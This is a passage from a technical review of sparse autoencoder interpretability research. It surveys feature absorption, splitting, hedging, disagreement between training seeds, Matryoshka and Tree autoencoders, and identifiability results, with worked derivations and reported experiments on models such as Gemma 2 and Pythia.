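The proof compares solutions along one path. It shows that the separate solution is not the best, but it does not rule out that a quite different dictionary would be better than either. It also assumes that the child never occurs without the parent.

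To see what training does, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on these activations. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever that rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed in the combined direction of both features. The other two latents still matched the two independent features.

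The common feature was present in every case where the child silenced its latent, so here the silence came from the autoencoder.

Less tidy data led to partial absorption. When the strength of the parent feature varied a little, its latent often still fired alongside the child's, but only weakly. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another run, 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent. The parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone. So absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy, though it is weaker without one.

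Absorption also occurred in an autoencoder that had no penalty on activity but kept an average of two latents active per input. The data had 12 features: a parent active on 40% of inputs, a child present in 60% of those cases, and ten independent features, each active on 15% of inputs. Giving each feature its own latent would require an average of 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14 active latents, slightly above the limit. If the child's latent also represents the parent, the parent's latent can stay off whenever the child is present, and the average falls to 1.9. Absorption therefore lets the autoencoder represent something else within the same limit, which improves the reconstruction.

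### Counting absorbed tokens

Chanin and colleagues next measured how common absorption is in language models. Their absorption rate for a letter works as follows:

1. Find the letter's main latents, including any splits, with k-sparse probing.
2. Collect the tokens on which all the main latents are silent but a linear probe on the activation gives the right letter.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much the model's score for the right letter would fall, relative to the other letters, if each active latent were zero.
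4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens beginning with S. The main latents are silent on 150 of them, and 60 of those pass the test in step 4. The other 90 do not count toward the absorption rate, which is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

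The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at cases. They report that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well, because in typical cases one latent has a far larger effect than all the others.

They applied the measure to Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and to autoencoders they trained on the early layers of two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Every autoencoder they tested showed some absorption. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, and it varied a good deal between letters. The derivation predicts the effect of sparsity. The effect of width may arise because a wider dictionary has more latents for single words, each of which can absorb the letter for its own word.

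In the sparsest dictionaries, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones. Relaxing the sparsity reduced the misses but added false alarms, until the latents in the least sparse dictionaries caught most of the right tokens and also fired on many wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though it varied by letter. Even the best latents never matched a linear probe. Some newer autoencoder designs reduce absorption, but changing the width or sparsity alone did not remove it.

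Chanin and colleagues expect the measure to undercount absorption. It misses cases in which two specific latents absorb the general feature together, and cases of partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2, because around layer 18 the model copies the letter from the word's position to the position where it will give its answer. After that, removing a latent at the word's position has little effect, whether or not there is absorption.

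A later version of the test, described in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), works at any layer because it measures each latent's contribution to the probe's direction instead of estimating its effect on the output. However, it no longer shows that the model uses the information in the absorbing latent.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied this version to 36 autoencoders for the same Gemma 2 model. Half were Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the K largest activations on each input. The widest of these, with about 65,000 latents, had absorption rates of 22 to 32% when L0 was between 20 and 40. No Top-K autoencoder with an L0 of 160 or more had a rate above 2.4%.

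The other half of the dictionaries used the ordinary sparsity penalty, and their absorption rates never exceeded 7.8%. But a low absorption rate means little unless the dictionary has a general latent for the letter, and the sparsest of these dictionaries had no real one. Their main latents fired on only 9 to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent had absorbed the rest.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tracked pairs of general and specific latents as L0 increased. At an L0 of 40 in the wide Top-K dictionary, the general latent fired in only 41% of the cases where a specific latent for the same letter fired. At 160 the figure was 91%, which is close to a proper hierarchy. At 640 the general latent fired on at least half the tokens of about nine letters, so it no longer indicated any particular one. Whether a letter looks absorbed, properly nested or mixed with others can therefore depend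 on the L0 that the researcher chooses.

In the toy experiment, the encoder subtracts the child's direction until the parent latent's activation is zero. In their Top-K autoencoders, however, the general latent usually still had a positive value before the selection. At K = 20, this was true of 85 to 96% of the tokens it missed, compared with 2 to 12% for a random latent. It stayed silent because other latents had larger values. It usually ranked far below the cutoff, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900 for K of 80 or more. The encoder still detects the letter on these tokens, but too weakly for the general latent to be selected.

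Some of these failures to fire are not caused by absorption. The latent for the letter B, for instance, tended to miss Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". No other latent represented the letter on those tokens, and the probe also did badly on missed tokens of this kind. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the model itself represents the first letter of these words weakly. The test therefore has to require a correct answer from the probe, because otherwise it would attribute gaps in the model to the autoencoder.

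Most of this evidence concerns the first letters of words, an unusual hierarchy in which each letter covers thousands of words and every word belongs to exactly one letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2, but the detailed measurements of width and sparsity come from first letters. The rates can't be assumed to hold for concepts such as deception, where nobody has equally clean labels.

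### How absorption differs from splitting

After an ordinary split, such as the one between the lowercase and uppercase latents for L, a researcher can recover the general category by treating the two latents as one. After absorption, the researcher has to find "short" and every other word for which some latent has absorbed the letter S. None of those latents would be labelled as having to do with S, and there is no rule for identifying the words.

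This is also why k-sparse probing detects splits but not absorption. Suppose the general latent fires on 900 of 1,000 tokens beginning with S and on no other tokens, and 50 other latents have each absorbed two of the remaining 100. The general latent's F1 score is 2 × 0.9 / 1.9, or about 0.947. Adding any one of the other latents raises the share of tokens found from 90% to 90.2% and the F1 score by about 0.001, far below the 0.03 increase that counts as a split.

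Some splits are less clean than the one for the letter L. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took the latents for each letter in a dictionary of about 4,000 latents and looked for their successors in a dictionary of about 65,000, both with an L0 of 40. They counted a latent as a successor if at least half of the tokens it fired on were also tokens the old latent fired on. A letter typically had 579 successors. Together these covered 75% of the old latent's tokens, and nearly two fired on each token they covered. No successor fired on the remaining quarter, so the difference between splitting and absorption is one of degree.

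Absorption can also make interventions unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change which letter the model gave by turning off the latent for a word's real first letter and turning on the latent for another. With the best dictionaries, this worked fairly well on average, but the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, since turning off latent 6510 has no effect on "short", where that latent is already off.

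The probe classifies "short" correctly, which suggests that the model's own category does not have the same gaps as the general latent.

### When a family direction replaces its members

Chanin and colleagues' derivation assumes that only one child is active at a time. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider cases where several children of the same parent are active together, such as apple, banana and pear for the parent fruit. They derive the exact penalty at which one latent for the whole family gives a lower loss than one latent for each child.

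In their model, the family has a direction v of length 1. Each child has the direction v + αr, where r is a direction of length 1 that belongs to that child alone. All these directions are at right angles to one another, and α measures how much the children differ from what they share. If k children are active, the activation is

x = kv + α(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)

The penalty here is λ for each active latent, however strongly it fires. There are two simple ways to represent x:

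- *Child coding* uses one latent for each active child. The reconstruction is exact, and the cost is λk.
- *Parent coding* uses a single latent with the direction v, firing at strength k. It leaves out the children's own parts, whose squared length is α²k, so the cost is α²k + λ.

Parent coding is cheaper when α²k + λ is less than λk. Rearranged, the condition is

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For example, when α = 0.5, α² is 0.25. Parent coding then has the lower loss once λ exceeds 0.5 with two active children, or about 0.31 with five. This threshold keeps falling towards 0.25 as the number of active children, k, grows, because one family latent replaces more child latents.

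Zhang, Yuan and colleagues use "absorption" for parent coding, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones. The opposite happened to "short", which fits Chanin and colleagues' use of the term, in which a specific latent takes over the general direction and the general latent does not fire. *HiPACE* notes that its boundary does not predict this second kind. A finding that a design "reduces absorption" can therefore mean two incompatible things.

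The formula still helps explain the spelling case. A token is one word, so k is 1. Parent coding then has a loss of α² + λ and child coding a loss of λ, so child coding has the lower loss at any penalty. A child latent's direction is v + αr, which contains the general direction, just as latent 1085 contains the direction for S.

Comparing losses also shows why a dictionary does not keep both levels. Representing x exactly with one latent for the family and one for each child's own part takes k + 1 active latents, while child coding takes k. In this model, then, keeping the general and specific concepts separate always gives a loss λ higher than child coding, even though a person would find that dictionary clearest.

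The evidence for the boundary is uneven. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues first compared the two losses on artificial data, and in all 30 settings the switch came within about 5% of the predicted penalty. That comparison confirms the algebra but involves no training. When they trained Top-K autoencoders in 16 settings, 12 switched within one step of the predicted K. The other four had the largest families, and their dictionaries contained a latent for the parent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

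The first test in a real model failed. For Pythia-160m, a small language model, the researchers had preregistered a prediction that across 50 families of nouns, the estimated boundary would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with how often one latent dominated the whole family. The correlation was +0.41. They traced much of this to family size, since one latent is more likely to dominate a small family by chance.

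They then devised a new measure based on the directions in the dictionary. On families they had set aside, it gave correlations of −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another, both in the predicted direction. Random groups of nouns did not reproduce these correlations. Because the researchers fixed the measure before looking at those families, the result is some evidence. But it comes from one small model, and they chose the measure after a prediction failed, so the result needs independent replication.

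### Whether training reaches the optimum

These derivations describe which dictionary has the lowest loss. Training changes the weights in small steps, and it may stop somewhere else.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain absorption as one of the points where training can stop. In their example, one latent fires only on Border Collies and another on all other dog breeds. They prove that hierarchies of this kind make such patterns possible, and they connect these patterns with points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss, even though a better solution exists.

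In Chanin and colleagues' account, by contrast, the absorbed solution has a lower loss than the separate one. Each account could be true of some cases, but they call for different remedies. A better training procedure could help an autoencoder that is stuck in a worse solution, but it would only bring the autoencoder closer to absorption if absorption has the lower loss.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested when training with many features recovers the true features and when it merges them through absorption. The experiment used 256 features in a 64-dimensional space, grouped into 128 pairs. In some or all of the pairs, one feature (the child) could occur only together with the other (the parent). Theorists had already proved that, for a single pair of this kind, the best dictionary is the absorbed solution, which has one latent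 for the parent and one for the combined direction of parent and child.

Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders, with 20 random starts in each of ten settings, and none met the standard for either recovering the features or merging them. Recovery required a separate latent for every feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merge required a latent very close to a combination of two features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the typical feature's best match had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and 10 to 28 times too many latents were active. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

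More training did not help. In the most promising setting with 256 latents, doubling the number of steps raised the typical similarity from 0.727 to 0.729. He then trained another 3,300 autoencoders with the faster, standard procedure, covering all 165 combinations of penalty, dictionary size and share of nested pairs. Again he found no recovery and no merge, though a third of these dictionaries had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered 256 features. The share of nested pairs made almost no difference, even when every feature was in a nested pair, but this comparison is imperfect because nesting a feature also made it much rarer.

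Plascencia notes that the proof for two features assumes each input gets the best possible list of activations. An autoencoder has to compute its list in a single step with a fixed encoder, so its own optimum may be different. The result shows that the outcome differed from the one the simpler theory describes, but not that training missed the autoencoder's own optimum.

Plascencia's setting is also very different from the dictionaries in which Chanin and colleagues found absorption. Without nesting, nearly half of Plascencia's 256 latents were active at once, even though only about eight features were. In the Gemma Scope dictionary that contains latent 6510, about one latent in 280 is active on a typical input.

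The design of the autoencoder probably matters as well. Plascencia used only the ordinary type, which penalizes activity. Tang and colleagues tested several types on much less crowded artificial data, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and used the same similarity threshold of 0.95 to count a feature as recovered. The ordinary type recovered none of the features, while a Top-K autoencoder recovered 85% of them.

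Chanin and colleagues observed absorption directly in three language models, so it does occur. But Plascencia's experiment makes it less safe to infer what a trained dictionary has learned from what would lower its loss. A proof that absorption lowers the loss gives a reason to expect absorption, but we have to examine the trained latents to find out whether it happened. Even an almost perfect reconstruction does not show that the latents match any features.

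## How much of the splitting and absorption comes from the autoencoder?

If the language model stays fixed and only the autoencoder changes, any change in the latents comes from the autoencoder. Researchers have made this comparison by varying the dictionary size, the random starting values, the number of active latents, the loss and the type of encoder.

The test is less informative when the latents stay the same, because two autoencoders with the same bias can learn the same latents even if those latents match nothing in the model. Some researchers therefore run the reverse test, applying the same kind of autoencoder to a model with random weights.

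### Changing only the random seed

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, in the same order.

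Latents have no natural order, so the researchers had to pair them up. They used an algorithm that gives every latent in one dictionary its own partner in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity between partners. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

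Many of the other latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted well where it would fire. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to fragments of longer words.

The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the ordinary sparsity penalty overlapped more than Top-K autoencoders did. Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of latents when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, partly because their dictionaries were smaller and used the ordinary penalty. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope autoencoder started from the same seed, so overlap among those dictionaries may partly reflect their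 common starting point.

Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. Absorption gets worse in sparser dictionaries and with longer training, but the disagreement shrinks in both cases. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in these dictionaries, although they note that the usual test for it suits a different part of the model.

The overlap between dictionaries can be low even if the model has a fixed list of features. For example, a model might have 1,000 common features, which every dictionary finds, and 9,000 rare ones, of which each dictionary finds a random 10%. Each dictionary then has 1,900 latents, and two dictionaries share about 1,090 of them, or 57%. If larger dictionaries find 20% of the rare features, they have 2,800 latents each and share about 1,360, or 49%. The overlap falls as the dictionaries grow, even though every latent matches a real feature.

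On this account, though, a latent found in only one dictionary should eventually turn up in others as researchers train more dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained nine, and on average about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in the other eight. The curve that best fitted the unmatched share as dictionaries were added levelled off above zero. That counts against the simple sampling account, but nine runs are too few to establish where the share would settle.

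An experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests another reason for the disagreement between runs. It kept each decoder direction close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Reconstruction was only about 6% worse than with unrestricted training, and the latents were about as interpretable. If good solutions exist close to many starting points, little in training pushes two runs toward the same dictionary.

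### Too few latents

Small dictionaries have a problem of their own, although the base64 and San Francisco examples might suggest that their general latents are sound and that a larger dictionary breaks them up. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that when a dictionary lacks room for two correlated features, one latent can blend them, which they call feature hedging.

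The parent and child features from the absorption example show how it works. The parent direction p occurs alone in 20% of inputs and together with the child direction c in 5%. Suppose the autoencoder has only one latent, with a direction of length 1, and fires it at whatever strength gives the best reconstruction:

- If the latent points along p, it reconstructs the first kind of input exactly and misses c in the second. The average squared error is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.
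- If the latent points along 0.973p + 0.230c, it is slightly wrong on the first kind of input and much less wrong on the second. The average error is 0.20 × 0.053 + 0.05 × 0.553, or about 0.038.

The blended latent has lower error than a pure one, and no direction does better. Its child component is about a quarter of its parent component, as the researchers also found when they trained a single-latent autoencoder on similar data. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent the blending, because the child never appears without the parent, so the blended latent fires no more often than a pure one. The latent took on a negative component of the second feature when the two features tended to exclude each other, and stayed pure when they were independent.

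Hedging, unlike absorption, comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as dictionaries get narrower, so changing a dictionary's size reduces one problem but worsens the other.

To look for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should shift as new latents take over the features it had blended in. The researchers compared each autoencoder with a copy trained for as long without the extra latents, and subtracted the shift expected along random directions. The Gemma dictionaries ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. All of them showed some shift, and it was largest in those with 4,096 latents or fewer.

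A broad latent in a small dictionary may therefore blend correlated features. If so, its "splitting" in a larger dictionary partly corrects that blending.

### Too few active at once

Having too few active latents can cause similar blending. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created data with five features at right angles to one another. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, and the first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with five latents recovered all the features when its L0, the average number of latents active per input, was 2. The researchers then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training mixed some of the first feature into the latents for the other four.

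A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. The trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features with the same number active. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by their error at a given sparsity, which here would favour the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

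The result also depended on whether L0 was lowered or raised to the correct value of 11 during training. The autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 recovered the features, but the one that started at 2 ended with many wrong latents.

These results suggest that L0 can have a right value, which depends on the data. Nobody knows that value for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so the average similarity between decoder directions should be lowest near the right L0, as it was in their artificial data. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that could use only a few latents also worked best at an L0 of about 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

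The evidence for a single right L0 is weaker in language models. One of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range. At an L0 of 750, some latents in another Gemma dictionary seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, so the best L0 may differ between latents. In the earlier absorption experiments, the best L0 for detecting first letters in the same Gemma model was between 25 and 100. Raising L0 can reduce blending and absorption, but it lowered the agreement between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

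The artificial data were also easy because they had fewer features than dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and L0 (20). When all features were equally common, a Top-K autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. One of the three, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200. It fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, whereas Top-K fixes the number for each input.

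When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the Top-K autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the other three autoencoders recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore have the right size and sparsity and still fail to learn the right latents.

### Protecting the general latents

If the loss causes absorption, a different loss should reduce it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tested this with a design named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains several dictionaries, each inside the next, and every one of them has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

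loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ is the reconstruction from the next dictionary, which includes the smallest one, and so on. In the main experiment, the five dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for the parent p, but only a larger dictionary has one for the child c. On the input p + c, the smallest dictionary has an error of 1 if the parent latent fires, because it misses only c, and an error of 2 if the parent latent does not fire. Absorption would therefore still reduce the number of active latents by one, but it would now raise the first term of the loss.

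The researchers compared ordinary and Matryoshka dictionaries on a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female names still fired on both.

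They then compared Matryoshka autoencoders with other designs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the first-letter test. At an L0 of 40 and a size of 65,536 latents, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer with the five nested dictionaries.

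About nine-tenths of the measured absorption and most of the splitting of first letters disappeared with no change to the language model, so for this property, most of both effects came from the autoencoder's loss. The Matryoshka loss is also biased, because it rewards general latents whether or not the model uses general categories. The presence of such a latent is therefore weak evidence about the model. In the first-letter case, the linear probe provides separate evidence that the general category can be read from the activations.

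The smallest nested dictionary is also narrow, so training pushes it to blend p and c, just as it does the single latent in the hedging example. This is why Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in Matryoshka autoencoders. Changing the weights of the nested losses gave a better balance between absorption and hedging, but both remained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

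### Building in a hierarchy

A Matryoshka dictionary puts general latents first but does not link each specific latent to a general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific latent a parent and lets it fire only when the parent fires. During training, it periodically assigns new parents to latents that have stopped firing.

Cao and colleagues also show that firing together is not enough to establish a hierarchy between latents. One latent fired mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning". Because it also always fired weakly on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", it counted as the parent of a latent for those words under the usual measure. They therefore require both latents to point roughly in the direction that a linear probe finds for the child's concept.

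In tests on GPT-2, Tree autoencoders had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka ones, and more of their pairs met this stricter standard. But many of the Tree autoencoders' latents never fired. The tree also forces parents and children to fire together, so their firing together is not evidence of a hierarchy in the model.

Levinson's proposed penalty for composite latents uses a second autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the first one's decoder directions while both are training. In GPT-2 large, the penalty reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5% and raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. It also split latents without enlarging the dictionary. For example, one latent for the word "too" became two, one for uses like "too hot" and one for uses like "me too". The strongest penalty increased the correlations, which Levinson attributes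 to forcing apart directions that do share structure. The effects were in the same direction in the larger Gemma 2 9B, but those autoencoders had not finished training.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) compares six types of autoencoder on image data. Its criteria for a hierarchy include that a child is more specific than its parent, that the parent fires whenever the child does, and that their activations rise and fall together. Most of the hierarchies it found had only two levels. One type of Matryoshka autoencoder produced deeper ones, including one with chickens under birds and roosters under chickens. An autoencoder with a fixed hierarchy met the firing requirement by design, but its child features were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning.

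Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the parent feature still fires but gets weaker as the child feature gets stronger. Matryoshka training reduced the hard form but left much of the soft one. The pattern was similar across three image encoders, the networks that supplied the activations, so the researchers think the autoencoder's training causes it. The encoder still influenced which concepts were grouped together. With CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, swimming pools and billiard tables shared the parent "pool".

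### What each encoder can detect

Even with unlimited data and perfect training, an encoder can only pick out regions of activation space with certain shapes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these shapes for common encoder designs.

In an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, a latent fires on every input on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant in which each latent has its own threshold.

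In a Top-K autoencoder, whether a latent fires depends on the other latents. This suits concepts that differ in the angle of their activations. But a Top-K autoencoder always uses K latents, so it suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. No single K fits both a concept that lies along a line and one that fills a five-dimensional space.

A ReLU encoder can fail to isolate a concept that differs from another only in strength. Suppose an activation of length 1 along some direction represents one concept, length 2 along the same direction represents another, and zero represents neither. A ReLU latent fires on only one side of a flat boundary, and no flat boundary separates 1 from both 0 and 2, so no latent can fire on the first concept alone. Comparing angles doesn't help either, because the two concepts have the same direction.

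Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and real activations, and found that autoencoders missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. An autoencoder they built with more flexible regions found some of the missing concepts. A concept may therefore be split among several latents because no single latent of that type can match its shape. Two dictionaries of the same type rest on the same assumption about shape, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the concepts have that shape.

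### Randomising the model

Some of what an autoencoder finds should still depend on what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Automated interpretability scores differed clearly between the trained and shuffled models, so the latents could not all have come from the text and the autoencoder alone.

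In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and in another they used the model as it was before training. A language model then described each latent, and they measured how well the description predicted the tokens on which the latent fired.

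In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, as in the one-layer experiment. In the largest, the scores of trained and randomised models overlapped. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if the token was repeated. The scores then fell to about chance.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, because each token is one of many possible tokens. A random network may preserve enough of the differences between tokens for an autoencoder to find them. A latent for a particular word could then be easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing about that word.

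In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in randomised models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring abstractness as well as interpretability. They also cite a chess experiment in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

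The experiment weakens some examples of splitting more than others as evidence about the model. An autoencoder might learn a separate latent for a common word from the text alone, so such a latent needs to be compared with those from a random model. The split of base64 into letters and digits is better evidence, because it matched a difference in the model's predictions that a random model would not show.

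### When two training runs have to agree

If two runs produce different dictionaries, they can't both be the one true list of the model's features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when two runs are guaranteed to agree. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two training runs would produce almost the same directions and almost the same activations on each input, ignoring the order of the latents and the signs of their directions.

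Two autoencoders with the same dictionary could still activate different latents for the same input. Suppose the dictionary has latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", with the last direction halfway between the other two. Activating either the first two latents or only the third can represent a blue square exactly, so "blue" could be active in one autoencoder and inactive in the other.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs will nearly agree on both the directions and the activations under certain conditions. The reconstruction error must be low, the activations must be varied enough, and latents must occur in many different combinations. The directions of latents that appear on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, must also be close to right angles. They express this last condition with a number δ:

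(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D contains the decoder directions, and z is any list of activations for the latents being considered, including negative ones. The closer δ is to 0, the closer the directions are to being at right angles to each other. The blue square dictionary fails badly because the three contributions cancel when z is 1 for "blue", 1 for "square" and −√2 for "blue square". Dz is then zero although ‖z‖² is 4, so δ must be at least 1.

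The researchers changed a Top-K autoencoder in three stages to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative activations, added a penalty for directions far from right angles to each other, and replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines its answer over several steps. They trained each version with different seeds on artificial data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, and on activations from Pythia-160M. "Overlap" below is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

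| Version | Artificial data: similarity of directions | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia: similarity of directions | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% |
| With right-angle penalty as well | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% |
| With multi-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 100% | 0.80 | 38% |

The final version gave almost the same result on every run with the artificial data. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is the training process. The activations may also not meet the theorem's conditions closely enough. The final version's error was 0.148 on Pythia, compared with 0.001 on the artificial data, and the theorem guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero.

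The condition on combinations also rules out a strict hierarchy, because it requires that for every latent, two inputs can share that latent and no other. If "dog" fires whenever "greyhound" does, any two inputs that share "greyhound" also share "dog". The theorem therefore doesn't cover a dictionary in which both latents fire correctly. If "greyhound" has absorbed "dog", the two never fire together and this obstacle disappears. So even an autoencoder that gave the same dictionary on every run could have a "dog" latent that never fires on greyhounds.

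## Do features settle once the dictionary is large enough?

Peng and colleagues argue that many features do settle. They accept that two training runs can disagree and that a general latent can disappear as a dictionary grows. But both could happen even if the model had a fixed list of features, which they call atoms, provided the dictionaries were too small or too sparse to hold the whole list. They assume that atoms exist, derive what dictionaries of increasing size should then contain, and test these predictions on dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents.

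### The postulate and what follows from it

The theory rests on a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the sum of feature directions equals the activation exactly. There are M atoms, at most K of them are active on any one input, and none has a negative strength. Their directions must also be different enough for the activation to determine the strengths. Formally, there is a constant γ above zero such that

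‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where A contains the atom directions. If two different lists of K strengths produced the same activation, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries and Av would be zero, which the condition forbids.

The postulate covers the whole activation on every input, which is more than most researchers mean by the linear representation hypothesis. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes the usual version as the view that networks represent many of their variables as directions.

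Theorem 1 compares the atoms with other dictionaries that also reproduce every activation exactly. It assumes that every combination of K atoms occurs, with varied strengths. Under this assumption, no other dictionary can reproduce every activation with fewer than K active latents, and one with fewer than M latents in total needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs. If M is 100,000 and K is 50, removing a single latent raises the number of active latents needed on some inputs from 50 to at least 100. Any dictionary with the same M and K must contain the same latents in a different order.

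The nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes describes every picture with one active latent instead of two, but it is not a counterexample because the pictures do not meet the theorem's assumption. No picture is both blue and red, and "blue" and "square" always have strength 1 when present. If some pictures were strongly blue and only slightly square, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce them all. The theorem also does not rule out other dictionaries with more than M latents and at least K active, so it shows that the atoms are unique only among smaller or sparser dictionaries.

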